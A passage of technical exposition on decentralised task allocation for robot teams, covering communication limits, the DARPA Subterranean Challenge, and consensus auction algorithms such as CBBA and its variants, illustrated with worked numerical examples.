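where f is the frequency, σ the conductivity of the water and μ its magnetic permeability. For sea water at a frequency of 1 megahertz, δ is about 25 centimetres. Two and a half metres away, the signal has about one 500-millionth of its original power. Wi-Fi uses much higher frequencies and fades within centimetres. A signal at 10 kilohertz has a skin depth of 2.5 metres, but it carries little data and needs a large antenna.

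Underwater robots usually communicate by sound, which travels at about 1,500 metres a second in water. A report to a planner three kilometres away and an order back spend four seconds in transit, compared with 20 millionths of a second by radio in air. Sound also carries far less data than radio, so a team that shares one acoustic channel can't carry out many rounds of bargaining. The delay slows decentralised methods that exchange many messages as well as central planners.

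Rock usually conducts less well than sea water, but enough of it still blocks the frequencies that robots use, so robots underground lose both satellite communication and satellite positioning. Radio can travel a long way down a straight tunnel because the walls reflect it. The signal weakens at every bend, junction or rockfall, and after a few corners a robot may be out of contact even a short distance from its base. It can drop small relay radios behind it as it goes, or turn round and bring its information back.

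### Forty objects in a mine

The best public test of robot teams under these conditions was the Subterranean Challenge, which DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran from 2018 to 2021. The final was held in September 2021 in a former limestone mine in Louisville, Kentucky. Each team had one hour to find 40 objects, including backpacks, mobile phones and dummies representing survivors. A team scored a point for each object it identified correctly and located to within five metres. Only one human supervisor could direct the robots during the run. A find counted only once it was reported to the base station, so a robot that found objects beyond radio range had to come back into contact before the team could score.

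*Dynamic task allocation approaches for coordinated exploration of Subterranean environments* (O'Brien et al., 2023) describes how Team CSIRO Data61, led by Australia's national science agency, had its robots divide the work among themselves. The robots looked for frontiers, the edges where mapped ground meets unexplored ground, and turned them into tasks. They bid for these tasks alongside their other jobs and settled conflicting claims by consensus with the teammates they could reach. The method extends the consensus-based bundle algorithm, a type of auction that needs no central auctioneer.

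This arrangement suited the mine because the list of tasks kept changing. A robot that rounded a corner might find three passages that no one at the base had seen, and it could start on one without waiting for an order. If it was out of contact, its teammates might later send another robot to the same passage. The team accepted some duplicated effort so that robots didn't stand idle.

Team CERBERUS, a group of universities and companies with legged and flying robots, relied more on its supervisor to divide the course among the robots, though they could also explore by themselves when they lost contact. Team MARBLE, led by the University of Colorado, also used robots that could work alone and a supervisor who made the larger strategic choices. It linked them through a mesh network, in which each radio passes on messages for the others.

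CERBERUS and CSIRO Data61 tied at 23 points. CERBERUS took first prize because it made its last successful report earlier. MARBLE came third with 18.

The tie shows that peer-to-peer allocation could work as well as the best teams' methods on real robots with real radio failures, but it is no evidence that peer-to-peer allocation worked better than a good supervisor. The scores can't show which approach is better anyway, because the teams also differed in their robots, sensors, maps and radios, and each had a single scoring run. If a team has a 58 per cent chance of finding each of 40 objects, independently of the others, luck alone shifts its score by about three points either way. Two equally good teams would then typically finish three or four points apart.

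Team CoSTAR, led by NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, also built its system around a single supervisor and robots that kept working when out of contact. With the same general design, it won the challenge's urban round, held in an unfinished nuclear power station in February 2020, and came fifth in the final with 13 points.

The leading teams all gave their robots onboard autonomy. A robot that had to wait for a person's instructions at every junction would have been useless after the first few bends, no matter who had assigned its tasks. Once each robot could explore alone, peer-to-peer allocation could help the team avoid sending two robots down the same passage, and it reduced the workload of a supervisor who had several robots to watch.

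### Demonstrations and daily use

Outside competitions, drone teams already inspect wind farms, monitor building sites and search for survivors after disasters. A central controller still generally directs them over mobile networks, according to Fraunhofer's *Innovation From Above* (2026). Fraunhofer, a German research organisation, is developing a decentralised mesh for such teams and expects it to be less vulnerable to interference. Because the mesh is still in development, that expectation is little evidence of how well it works.

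In an October 2016 demonstration, the Pentagon released 103 small drones called Perdix over California and described them as a team with no leader. In tests that DARPA reported in November 2018, with up to six real aircraft and 24 simulated ones, drones in its CODE programme divided objectives among themselves and kept working when they lost contact with their human commander. The CODE tests address the question more directly than an outage does, because the organisers set out to interrupt the links. But a programme demonstrating technology it paid for has an interest in success, and neither event compared the decentralised team with a central planner that had a backup.

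Claims about regular use come mainly from Ukraine. Fink and Westlake (2026) write in *NATO Drones* that software from the company Swarmer has supported more than 100,000 combat missions since April 2024, many of them under electronic interference. They describe drones that exchange information and divide tasks through linked communications, while a human operator supervises and makes the critical decisions. Fink and Westlake disclose that they develop these systems themselves.

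The 100,000 figure is hard to interpret because it would include missions in which the software only helped one drone to navigate. Even when the software divides tasks among several drones, a ground computer could be making the decision and sending out the result. To show that the drones allocated tasks among themselves, a maker would have to report how many missions involved several drones, how often they lost contact with the operator, and whether they reassigned work while out of contact.

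Independent reporting suggests a smaller scale. In September 2025 the Wall Street Journal quoted a Ukrainian officer whose unit had used Swarmer's software more than 100 times, typically with three drones. This evidence of repeated use by someone other than the maker counts for more than a single staged flight. But three drones and three tasks can be paired in only six ways, which any of the drones or a laptop on the ground could check quickly. In a team that small, the case for letting the drones decide depends almost entirely on how often they lose contact with the laptop.

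## How can robots divide tasks by auction without an auctioneer?

Robots can hold an auction without an auctioneer if each keeps a table of the best bids it knows of and regularly compares it with its neighbours' tables. A high bid then spreads from robot to robot until the whole team has it, and each robot can see the winners in its own table. *Consensus-Based Decentralized Auctions for Robust Task Allocation* (Choi, Brunet and How, 2009) describes two such algorithms. The consensus-based auction algorithm (CBAA) gives each robot one task, and the consensus-based bundle algorithm (CBBA) gives each robot a list of tasks. Both come from Brunet's thesis, *Consensus-based auctions for decentralized task assignment* (2008). CSIRO's robots in the Louisville mine used an extension of CBBA.

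### One task per robot

In CBAA, a robot's bid for a task is its score for that task. Each robot keeps a bid table with one entry per task, showing the highest bid it knows of and which robot made it. All the entries start empty.

The robots work in rounds, and each round has a bidding phase and an exchange phase. In the bidding phase, a robot without a task considers only the tasks on which it can beat the bid in its table. If yᵢⱼ is the highest bid for task j in robot i's table, the robot may bid only where sᵢⱼ > yᵢⱼ. Among those tasks it picks the one with its highest score and enters its bid. In the exchange phase, neighbours send each other their tables, and for every task the higher bid replaces the lower:

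yᵢⱼ ← max yₖⱼ, over robot i itself and all its neighbours k.

If a robot finds that a teammate has bid more for its task, it gives up the task and bids again in the next round. A fixed rule, such as preferring the robot with the lower ID number, settles ties.

In the running example, the robots form the line A–B–C. Their scores for tasks 1, 2 and 3 are still 10, 9 and 2 for A, 9, 4 and 3 for B, and 5, 6 and 5 for C. Their tables develop as follows, with entries in the same task order.

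| | A's table | B's table | C's table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1, after bidding | A 10, –, – | B 9, –, – | –, C 6, – |
| Round 1, after exchange | A 10, –, – | A 10, C 6, – | B 9, C 6, – |
| Round 2, after bidding | A 10, –, – | A 10, C 6, B 3 | B 9, C 6, – |
| Round 2, after exchange | A 10, C 6, B 3 | A 10, C 6, B 3 | A 10, C 6, B 3 |

A and B both start by bidding on task 1, and B loses it as soon as A's table arrives. After round 1, C's table still wrongly shows B as the winner of task 1, but the next exchange corrects this. In round 2, B can't beat A's bid of 10 on task 1 or C's bid of 6 on task 2, so it takes task 3. A gets task 1, C gets task 2 and B gets task 3, for a total of 10 + 6 + 3 = 19 points.

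The best assignment is worth 23. To reach it, A would have to move to task 2 and C to task 3, each losing one point, so that B could gain six by taking task 1. The bidding gives A no reason to move, because A's bid wins the task without reducing what A gains from it, unlike the prices that led each robot to the right task earlier. Under conditions covered later, the total is always at least half of the best possible.

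For these three robots, a planner on B would have found a better plan with fewer messages. The auction's advantage is that no robot has a special role. If A had failed before the start, B and C would have followed the same rules, and neither would have had to decide whether to take over.

### Routes and bundles

A team with more tasks than robots could run CBAA repeatedly, giving each robot one more task each time. Brunet tested this and found it gave much worse allocations than CBBA and took longer. Robots could instead bid on whole sets of tasks, but there are too many to consider. With 35 tasks and at most five per robot, each robot would have 384,167 possible sets.

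CBBA avoids this by having each robot build a single bundle, one task at a time, and bid on each task separately. The bid is the marginal score, meaning the amount by which the task would raise the score of the robot's route. Let S(p) be the total score of a route p, and let p ⊕ₙ j be the same route with task j inserted at position n. The robot tries every position and bids

cᵢⱼ = maxₙ [S(p ⊕ₙ j) − S(p)].

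The robot adds the task with the highest marginal score, provided its bid beats the bid listed for that task in its table. Then it recalculates the marginal scores for the longer route and repeats, until its bundle is full or it can't beat any more bids. The robot keeps two lists of the same tasks, because the order it added them (the bundle) can differ from the order it will visit them (the path).

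Suppose a place in a corridor is worth 20 points, minus one for every metre a robot travels before reaching it. Robot A stands at the 5-metre mark and robot B at the 10-metre mark. Place X is at 8 metres and place Y at 0.

A adds X first and bids 20 − 3 = 17 for it. Going on to Y would then add 9 points, because A would arrive after 11 metres. Visiting Y before X would add only 5, because it would delay the visit to X, so A bids 9 for Y. B bids 18 for X and 10 for Y, which it would reach after 10 metres. After they exchange bids, B wins both because its bids are higher.

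A now has an empty bundle. Y is 5 metres from A's starting position and worth 15 to A, which beats B's 10. A takes Y in the second round, while B keeps X, and the team earns 18 + 15 = 33 points. If B had visited both places, it would have earned 28.

A bid 9 for Y in the first round because it expected to visit X first. Once it lost X, that bid was out of date, whether or not B wanted Y. If A had kept the bid, a robot able to earn only 12 from Y could have outbid it. CBBA therefore requires a robot that loses a task to release every task it added after that one and rebuild the rest of its bundle. The robot can keep the tasks it added earlier, because their bids didn't depend on the lost one.

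### Timestamps and the three rules

Releasing tasks creates a problem that CBAA doesn't have. In CBAA, a robot gives up a task only when it finds a higher bid, so the highest bidder always keeps the task. In CBBA, a robot may release a task on which it was the highest bidder, so its bid may still be circulating after it has given up the task.

Suppose A loses X, releases Y and then fills its bundle with other places. Its old bid of 9 for Y is still in its teammates' tables. If they always kept the higher bid, a robot that could earn 8 from Y would never bid, and nobody would go there. The robots need a way to tell that A's withdrawal is newer than its bid.

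Each robot therefore keeps a timestamp for every teammate, showing when it last received news of that teammate, directly or through others. In the exchange phase, neighbours send each other their lists of winners, winning bids and timestamps. For 8 robots and 35 tasks, each message contains 35 + 35 + 8 = 78 numbers. For each task, the receiver then updates its entry by copying the sender's, resets it to empty, or leaves it alone.

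The choice depends on whom the sender and receiver each have down as the winner. There are 17 combinations, and the main ones are these:

| Winner in sender's table | Winner in receiver's table | Receiver's action |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | Receiver | Update if the sender's bid is higher |
| Nobody | Sender | Update, which clears the entry |
| A third robot | The same third robot | Update if the sender has newer news of that robot |
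| Receiver | Sender | Reset |
| Receiver | Nobody | Leave |

Most of these rules follow from each robot having the most reliable information about its own bundle. If the receiver's table lists the sender as a task's winner but the sender's table lists no winner, the sender must have released the task. In the reset case, each robot's table names the other as the winner. Neither holds the task, so the receiver clears the entry and both can bid again.

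Timestamps don't help when a robot breaks down without releasing its tasks, because its last bids stay in every table and no newer message cancels them. The team needs an extra rule, such as ignoring the bids of any robot that has been silent for too long. Designers of standby planners face the same problem of choosing how long to wait.

### Why the bidding comes to an end

It isn't obvious that all this releasing and bidding again will ever stop. Choi and colleagues proved that it does under three conditions. The robots carry out their rounds in step, the communication graph is connected and doesn't change, and the scores have diminishing returns. The last condition means that a task never becomes worth more to a robot because the robot has already taken others:

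cᵢⱼ(b) ≥ cᵢⱼ(b ⊕ m)

for every bundle b and every other task m that the robot could add to it. Rewards that shrink the later a robot arrives tend to fit, since extra stops delay the robot.

Under these conditions, CBBA produces the same allocation as a central greedy procedure. That procedure finds the highest score in the team, assigns that task to that robot, recalculates the scores and repeats. In the running example, it would pick A and task 1 for 10 points, then C and task 2 for 6, then B and task 3 for 3, as CBAA did. CBBA reaches this allocation within N × D rounds, where D is the network diameter and N is the number of assignments, which is the smaller of the number of tasks and the team's total task capacity.

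The proof follows the greedy procedure pair by pair. The first pair has the highest score of all, so its robot puts the task first in its bundle in round 1. No teammate can ever bid more, because with diminishing returns a robot bids highest for a task when its bundle is empty, and none of those bids is higher than this one. The robot also can't lose the task through the release rule, because it added no task before this one. The first pair is therefore permanent from the start, and every robot knows of it after D rounds.

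No other robot can outbid the robot in the second pair for its task either, because the greedy procedure has already compared all the remaining scores. But that robot may at first bid too little for the task if it has put the first pair's task at the front of its own bundle. Within D rounds it learns that it has lost the first pair's task, releases everything after it in the bundle and makes its full bid. That bid is permanent too, and reaches every robot within another D rounds. Each further pair adds at most D rounds, for a total of at most N × D.

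The running example has three assignments and a diameter of 2, so the limit is six rounds, but the robots needed only two. Robots usually finish well within the limit because pairs in different parts of the network can settle at the same time. But the limit grows quickly as a team stretches out. Ten robots in a line with 30 tasks could need up to 270 rounds.

A robot can't tell from its own table that the bidding is over, since a higher bid may still be on its way from the far end of the network. In *Allowing Non-Submodular Score Functions in Distributed Task Allocation*, Johnson, Choi and colleagues have the team stop once the bids have stayed the same for more than 2D rounds, where D is the network's diameter. The example network has a diameter of 2, so the robots would wait five rounds and spend longer confirming their agreement than reaching it. They would also have to know the diameter,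 or at least an upper limit on it.

The proof requires only that news of each permanent bid spreads through the team, so robots don't all need to broadcast their whole tables in every round. In the variant presented in *Event Driven CBBA with Reduced Communication* (Sao, Ho and colleagues, 2025), a robot broadcasts only when a bid or a winner in its table has changed. The limit of N × D rounds still holds and the allocation is the same. In simulations with 5 to 50 agents, this cut the number of broadcasts by up to 52 per cent. However, if a broadcast is lost, a robot in this variant sends nothing more until something else in its table changes, whereas standard CBBA sends the same information again in the next round.

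The argument also extends to networks that change, provided that the links appearing over any ρ consecutive rounds together connect the whole team. In each such period, news that hasn't reached everyone reaches at least one more robot. In a team of n robots, it therefore reaches everyone within ρ(n − 1) rounds, which replaces D. If A and B can talk only in even rounds and B and C only in odd ones, ρ is 2, so news reaches everyone within four rounds and the three assignments settle within twelve. If the team splits permanently, no such ρ exists, and each group settles on its own allocation.

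### When one task makes another cheaper

Many sensible scores don't have diminishing returns. Suppose each place is worth 21 points and each metre of travel subtracts 2. Robot A is at the start of a corridor, robot B is 21 metres along it, and the two places are at 10 and 11 metres. Visiting the nearer place earns A 21 − 20 = 1 point. Visiting only the farther place would earn A 21 − 22 = −1, but visiting it after the nearer one adds 21 − 2 = 19, because it is only a metre further. Any team that tries to keep its total travel down, as under MinSum, will meet cases like this, because a place next to one that a robot is already visiting adds almost no travel.

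With these scores, the auction never ends. In round 1, A bids 1 for the place at 10 metres and 19 for the place at 11. B, coming from the other end, bids 1 for the place at 11 and 19 for the place at 10. Each robot has lost the first task in its bundle, so each releases both tasks. In round 2, neither can make a winning bid, and the tables become empty. Round 3 repeats round 1. Johnson and colleagues use a cycle like this, with two robots and two tasks, and warn that there is no simple way to detect such cycles, because they can involve any number of robots and tasks. Breaking one cycle doesn't stop the team from falling into another.

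The release rule is partly responsible. Mirzaei and Esposito (2014), in *An Alloy Verification Model for Consensus-Based Auction Protocols*, used a program that searches small cases exhaustively for failures. They found that robots following the protocol could fail to agree when their scores lacked diminishing returns and they released later tasks. Dropping the release rule would end the cycle in the corridor, because each robot would keep the task for which it had bid 19. But A and B would then each travel 11 metres to the place further from them, and each would lose a point. The team would score −2, whereas one robot visiting both places would earn 20.

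Choi and colleagues had suggested that a robot should never bid more for a task than it had bid in the previous round. This rule prevents cycles, but it can also leave a task unassigned. In the corridor, neither robot could bid in round 2, so under this rule neither could ever bid above zero again, and both places would go unvisited.

Johnson and colleagues' solution is to separate the score that a robot uses to choose its tasks from the bid that it announces. The robot still picks tasks by their true marginal scores, but it caps each bid at the lowest bid already in its bundle:

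announced bid = min(true marginal score, all earlier bids in the bundle).

In the corridor, A still adds the second place because it is worth 19, but announces a bid of only 1. B does the same, so the robots are tied on both places. If ties go to A, A keeps both places and the team earns the full 20 points. B loses its first task, can't beat A's bid of 1 with its own bid of 1, and stays where it is.

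This works because the bids in a bundle now never rise from one task to the next. They could therefore have come from a score with diminishing returns, and the other robots see only the bids. The auction therefore ends, as long as a robot in the same situation always calculates the same score. However, the guarantee about plan quality covers only the hypothetical score that would have produced those bids, not the real one.

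In simulations with six robots, the capped bids scored much higher than the usual workaround of calculating the travel to each place as if the robot went straight there from its starting point. They also did about as well as a central greedy planner using the true scores. *Distributed Observation Scheduling and Sensor Fusion For Large Agile Constellations* (2026) uses capped bids for satellites that choose what to observe, because each satellite gets its scores by solving a scheduling problem, and those scores don't strictly have diminishing returns.

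Capping doesn't help with a task that is worthless unless another robot does a second one, such as lifting one end of a beam. Baseline CBBA can't express this dependency. *Decentralized Task Allocation with Coupled Constraints in Complex Missions*, by Whitten, Choi and colleagues, extends CBBA to let a robot bid on one end of the beam in the hope that a teammate will bid on the other. The robot counts the rounds in which nobody does, and releases the task after a set number. Its attempts are limited so that it doesn't keep bidding and withdrawing for ever. If the robots wait too few rounds, they give up on joint tasks they could have done, but waiting too long makes the whole auction slower to settle.

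### Robots with different information

The soccer robots described earlier avoid conflicts by making sure they all have the same scores before they plan. CBBA's robots have to agree only on the winners. A bid is a number, so a robot can compare a teammate's bid with its own without knowing what map, battery level or wind estimate produced it.

Suppose C has a faulty map and calculates its score for task 1 as 12 instead of 5. If each robot solved the whole assignment problem from its own data, B and C would both go to task 1, and no robot would do task 3.

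In the auction, C's bid of 12 wins task 1. The news takes two rounds to reach A, which then takes task 2 from B, and B ends up with task 3. After four rounds all the tables match, and each robot has a different task. The bids add up to 24 points, but because C earns only 5 from task 1, the team gets 5 + 9 + 3 = 17.

That is two points less than the auction would have earned with correct scores, and one point less than the plan with the conflict, in which A and B would have earned 9 each while C's trip was wasted. A plan without conflicts can therefore score lower than one with a conflict. Avoiding conflicts matters most when every task has to be done, or when a conflict is dangerous, as with the two drones and the landing pad. The algorithm doesn't check whether bids are realistic, so an honest mistake has the same effect as a false bid.

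This tolerance of differing information is one reason to use CBBA where robots observe different things. *Consensus Based Task Allocation for Angles-Only Local Catalog Maintenance of Satellite Systems* (2026) counts it among the algorithm's strengths. The robots must still agree on what the tasks are. If two drones see the same survivor from different sides and list two tasks, the auction may send a drone to each, duplicating the work even though the robots' tables agree.

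### Bidding without a common clock

CBBA lets every robot calculate its own bids, but all the robots have to exchange tables at the same time. Johnson, Ponda and colleagues (2011) found this hard to arrange in a real team, as they report in *Asynchronous Decentralized Task Allocation for Dynamic Environments*. With a fixed time for each round, robots that finished early sat idle if the time was long, and slower robots missed the exchange if it was short. Both could happen in the same round. Having each robot wait until it had heard from all the others would avoid this, but then one robot flying out of range could hold up the whole team.

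ACBBA, the asynchronous version of CBBA, has no rounds. Each robot runs two processes side by side, and neither has to wait for a teammate. One receives messages and updates the bid table, and the other rebuilds the bundle from time to time if there is new information.

Without rounds, messages can arrive late or in the wrong order, and the time of the last contact no longer shows which of two bids is newer. ACBBA therefore attaches to each bid the time when the bidder made or last confirmed it. Suppose A bids 9 for Y, withdraws, and the withdrawal reaches C before the bid does. C can tell from the times that the bid is older, and ignore it.

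The message-handling rules also become more detailed, because the receiver has to decide what to pass on as well as what to record. If a message contains something new, the receiver updates its table and forwards the new information. If the message only repeats what is in the table, the receiver sends nothing, so traffic dies down once the robots agree. If a robot receives a lower bid for a task it holds, it sends out its own bid again, with a new time where necessary, to clear up the confusion. If two robots each list the other as the winner, the receiver resets its entry and sends out a message so that the others can resolve the conflict too.

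In a test with 8 agents, 35 tasks and at most five tasks per agent, the agents sent most of their messages within about a tenth of a second. They sent 956 messages in total, or about 27 per task, counting each broadcast as one message. Johnson and colleagues then started with 10 tasks and added another every 0.2 seconds. Each new task set off about 50 messages, which stopped before the next task appeared. When they added a task every 0.05 seconds, the messages almost never stopped. Traffic stayed steady, but the team no longer reached a point where every agent had finished.

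A robot in such a team can't wait for everyone to agree before it sets off. But a new task usually concerns only the few robots near it, and the others can carry on with their bundles unchanged. In ACBBA, each robot decides for itself that its bundle is settled once it has received nothing relevant to its own table for longer than a set time. In the tests, the longest gap between relevant messages hardly depended on the number of agents or tasks, so a suitable waiting time can be measured in advance. Johnson and colleagues caution that the gap may be different on other networks. On a slow or unreliable one, a robot could mistake a delay for agreement and set off towards a task it had already lost.

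ACBBA also lets a single robot replan on its own. If a drone discovers a survivor directly below it, it can drop its whole bundle and rebuild it around the new task. It sends its teammates its new bids and its withdrawals from the old tasks, and only those that bid on a released task need to change their plans. Under CBBA, the entire team would have to replan.

Recent implementations follow the same pattern. In the ACBBA that Lott and Honary tested, each robot tries inserting every candidate place at every position in its route, which it plans up to a fixed number of places ahead. Their version of CBAA uses some of the same efficiency measures. Robots send only changed entries, and they pass on valid information about other robots' bids as well as their own. A message releasing a task cancels only the bid it refers to, so a late withdrawal can't erase a stronger bid that a teammate has made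 in the meantime.

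## What other ways are there to allocate tasks without a centre?

In an auction without an auctioneer, the robots avoid conflicts by agreeing on the highest bid for each task. They can instead agree on the facts behind a plan or on the plans themselves, or each robot can agree only with the neighbours whose choices affect its own. Some teams allocate tasks with almost no agreement.

The choice affects how long the robots must wait before they can act. In *Decentralized Task Allocation Using Local Information Consistency Assumptions*, Johnson, Choi and colleagues distinguish methods that need some information to be the same across the whole team from methods in which each robot works from its own best estimate. Team-wide agreement lets the robots make a joint plan, but information has to cross the entire network before any robot can rely on it, and a split network can delay it indefinitely.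 Robots that use local estimates can act sooner, partly because most conflicts arise between robots close together in the network, but their plans may be incompatible.

### Agreeing on the facts

In the Decentralized Hungarian-Based Algorithm (DHBA), robots share their data and all run the same planner, like the soccer robots described earlier. Each robot keeps a table of each robot's cost for each task. *Communication-Aware Multi-Agent Metareasoning for Decentralized Task Allocation* (Carrillo, Yeotikar and colleagues, 2021) describes two alternating phases. In the first, a robot runs the Hungarian method on its table to find its own task. In the second, it broadcasts the table and updates it from the tables it receives.

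In the running example, the tables would hold scores instead of costs. Each robot on the line A–B–C has the full table after two rounds, and all three then find the 23-point plan. The auction reached only 19 points in the same number of rounds. *Autonomous solids with self-determined topology, nonreciprocity and mechanical activity* (2026) applies the same idea to a material whose particles rearrange themselves. Each particle senses only its surroundings and starts with part of the cost table. The particles pass on what they have until all of them are solving the same problem.

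Even a small difference in the data can send two robots to the same task. Suppose robot A is 10 metres from task 1 and 12 from task 2, while robot B is 11 metres from task 1 and 14 from task 2. Sending A to task 2 and B to task 1 takes 12 + 11 = 23 metres of travel, one less than the reverse. But B has just moved, and A's table still lists B's old distance from task 1, which was 13 metres. With that figure, the same plan would take 25 metres and the reverse 24, so A heads for task 1. B has the correct figures and also heads for task 1, so nobody does task 2.

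Such a small error matters here because the two plans are almost equally good. If the differences between two robots' tables add up to less than the gap between the best plan and the next best, both robots choose the same plan. Here the gap is one metre and the error is two. A large team may have many nearly tied plans, in which case its robots' tables have to match very closely.

Sun and Escamilla (2021), in *Uncertainty-Aware Task Allocation for Distributed Autonomous Robots*, point out that most distributed methods assume the robots' data converge faster than the situation changes. Their planner allows for uncertain positions by solving the assignment for several carefully chosen sets of possible positions and combining the answers. In a simulation with flying robots, this cut the total cost by 30 per cent compared with ignoring the uncertainty. The simulation had a single decision-maker,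 though, so it doesn't show that several robots with different estimates would choose compatible plans.

The amount of data robots must share depends on how their costs are determined. For 8 robots and 35 tasks, a full cost table has 280 numbers, compared with 78 in a CBBA message. If costs are distances and every robot has the same map, the robots need to share only their positions, which takes 16 numbers. Each robot must still send any costs that depend on its own battery or sensors. *A Distributed Version of the Hungarian Method* (2018) also distributes the algorithm's computation among the robots, which communicate only with their neighbours, over links that may change or work in only one direction.

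### Cloning robots to give them several tasks

The Hungarian method gives each robot at most one task. The Distributed Matching-by-Clone Hungarian-Based Algorithm (DMCHBA) lets a robot take several by entering it in the cost table more than once. With two robots and five tasks, each robot gets three clones with identical costs, which makes six clones. The table has to be square, so the algorithm adds a pseudotask that involves no work. A single run of the Hungarian method then gives every clone one task, and each robot collects its clones' tasks and puts them in order.

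Cloning shares the tasks out evenly, even when an uneven split would mean less travel. Suppose robot A is at the start of a corridor, robot B is 20 metres along it, and the places to visit are at 1, 2, 3 and 4 metres. Each robot has two clones, so each must take two places. B takes the places at 3 and 4 metres and travels 17 metres to visit both. A could have visited all four by travelling 4 metres. The table doesn't show this because it lists the distance from each robot to each place, but not the distances between places.

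Samiei reports in *Distributed Matching-by-Clone Hungarian-Based Algorithm* that DMCHBA beat CBBA and two other methods on both total cost and running time over 1,000 simulations. Lott and Honary found more mixed results with four robots, ten places and perfect communication. They compared routes in the 68 of 100 test cases where all five of their multi-task methods settled on a plan. DMCHBA's longest route had a median of 22.5 steps, against 40 for ACBBA, the asynchronous version of CBBA. But its median total travel was 70 steps, against 61.5 for ACBBA. Sharing places evenly therefore suits MinMax better than MinSum, at least when the places are scattered at random.

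### Predicting teammates and checking their claims

In the Hybrid Information and Plan Consensus algorithm (HIPC), each robot uses shared facts to plan for itself and for the teammates whose behaviour it can predict, then keeps only its own part of the plan. It announces its tasks and bids in case its predictions are wrong, and the team settles conflicts much as in CBBA. Good predictions reduce the number of messages and the time needed, because a robot can avoid bidding against a teammate for a task the teammate is about to win.

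Suppose that in the running example A has damaged a wheel and its score for task 1 has fallen from 10 to 5, but B and C still have the old score. Each robot plans greedily, assigning the robot and task with the highest remaining score first. B and C predict that A will take task 1, so C claims task 2 and B claims task 3. A has the correct score and claims task 2 with a bid of 9, which beats C's 6. If B and C kept predicting that A would take task 1, no robot would do it.

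HIPC therefore has each robot compare its teammates' claims with its predictions. If a teammate's claims repeatedly differ from its predictions, the robot stops predicting that teammate but still respects the teammate's claims. B and C then plan only for themselves, with task 2 already taken. B gets task 1 and C gets task 3, and the team earns 9 + 9 + 5 = 23 points.

In tests, Johnson, Choi and How (2014) found that this approach let a team agree faster even when its members had inconsistent information (*The hybrid information and plan consensus algorithm with imperfect situational awareness*). It requires more computing per robot than a plain auction, since each robot plans for several. Until a robot has seen enough mismatches to drop a bad prediction, it may also keep leaving a task to a teammate that won't do it.

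### Dropping one task and keeping the rest

A robot that loses a task under CBBA also gives up everything it added to its bundle afterwards. The Performance Impact algorithm (PI) has it drop only the lost task. Robots compare claims by a task's significance, which is the travel its current owner would save by not doing it. If C(p) is the cost of route p, and p ⊖ j is the same route without task j, then

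significance of j = C(p) − C(p ⊖ j).

Another robot takes the task if inserting it into its own route adds less cost than the current robot would save by dropping it. If nothing else changes, the team's total cost falls by the difference.

Suppose robot A is at the start of a corridor and robot B is 10 metres along it. A has claimed places at 4 and 8 metres. Skipping the place at 8 metres would save A 4 metres of travel, and B can reach it by travelling 2, so B takes it. The place A keeps, at 4 metres, had a significance of zero while A had to pass it on the way to 8. Its significance is now 4 metres, so A has to recalculate and announce the new value.

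Because these values change whenever a route changes, two robots that act at the same time can keep making and undoing the same change. This can happen to A and B in the 21-metre corridor where CBBA's bidding never ended. They start at opposite ends again, with A visiting the place at 10 metres and B the place at 11. Each travels 10 metres and could take over the other's place by travelling one metre more. If both do so in the same round, each claims both places. A passes the place at 10 metres anyway, so its claim there has a significance of 0 against B's 1, and A wins it. B wins the place at 11 metres in the same way. Each robot then drops the place it has just added, which restores the original allocation. The team still travels 20 metres, though one robot could have visited both places by travelling 11.

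In Lott and Honary's ten-place tests with perfect communication, PI reached a complete, conflict-free plan in 97 of 100 cases but kept it unchanged in only 70. Cycles like the one in the corridor may partly explain this. In *A distributed task allocation method for heterogeneous UAVs*, Yan and Xia extend PI to cover deadlines, new tasks and imperfect communication, and replace its rule for resolving conflicts.

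A simpler way to settle claims is by rank. In *Fast Consensus for Fully Distributed Multi-Agent Task Allocation* (Turner, Meng and colleagues, 2018), every robot makes the same constant bid, so the robot with the lower number wins each conflict. The top-ranked robot never loses a task, the next loses tasks only to the first, and so on. Robots can use different methods to choose their tasks. In simulations, the team allocated more tasks in less time than with an extension of CBBA. But rank doesn't reflect which robot is better at a task. In the running example, giving A the top rank and C the lowest yields 19 points, and reversing the order yields 17.

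### Breeding plans for the whole team

In the decentralised genetic algorithm (DGA), each robot keeps a collection of complete plans, each with a route for every member of the team. It improves them by imitating evolution: it selects good plans, combines parts of them, makes random changes, and repairs any plan that omits or repeats a task. In Lott and Honary's version, a robot keeps 30 plans and runs 25 generations each time it replans. It then follows its own route in the best plan and sends teammates the routes that have changed. The teammates rebuild the plan from these routes and keep it if it improves on what they have.

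DGA can score a whole plan by its longest route or its total travel, so it doesn't have to build a plan one task at a time. In the same 68 test cases, it had the lowest median on both measures, with 21 steps for the longest route and 50 in total. It took 1.35 seconds of computing to settle on a plan, compared with about 0.005 seconds for DMCHBA.

A good plan helps only if the teammates follow it too. Suppose A's best plan sends A to place X and B to place Y, while B's best plan is equally short but swaps the two. If each robot follows its own plan, both go to X and nobody goes to Y, even though neither plan contains a conflict by itself. DGA therefore relies on the robots' best plans becoming the same, or at least compatible, before the robots set off.

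### Trading tasks in pairs

Two robots can also improve a plan by trading tasks, without involving any others. *A Gossip-Based Approach for Measurement Task Allocation and Routing in Multi-Robot Systems* (Chakraa, Deplano and colleagues, 2025) uses such trades to shorten the longest route of an inspection team. The method borrows from gossip protocols, in which computers spread information by exchanging it in pairs. It starts from a workable plan and goes through the pairs of robots that have a sensor in common, in random order. In each pair, the robot with the longer route offers the other its tasks one by one. The other robot plans a new route that includes the offered task, using 2-opt, a standard procedure that removes detours by reversing parts of a route. If the new route is shorter than the first robot's current route, the second robot takes the task.

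In the corridor used earlier to compare MinSum and MinMax, the robots stand at 0 and 14 metres. If the first is due to visit both places, at 4 and 8 metres, its route is 8 metres long, not counting the trip home. The second robot declines the place at 4 metres because it would have to travel 10 metres to get there, but accepts the one at 8 metres, which is only 6 metres away. The longest route falls from 8 metres to 6, which is the best possible.

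No trade can make the longest route longer, and the procedure stops after a full pass without improvement. Chakraa and colleagues prove that it always ends, using these rules and the fact that the number of possible plans is finite. The team also has a complete plan after every finished trade. However, the procedure goes through all compatible pairs, and stopping requires knowing that a full pass brought no improvement. Robots with short-range radios could trade only with their neighbours and would need another way to decide when to stop. If a link fails during a handover, both robots can end up with the task, or neither.

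Pairwise trading can get stuck as well. In the running example, the auction left A with task 1, B with task 3 and C with task 2, for 19 points. No swap between two robots raises the total. The robots could reach 23 points through a three-way trade in which A gives task 1 to B, B gives task 3 to C, and C gives task 2 to A. They could also get there in two swaps, first between B and C, which leaves the total at 19, and then between A and B. But robots that accept swaps without a gain could go on swapping for ever.

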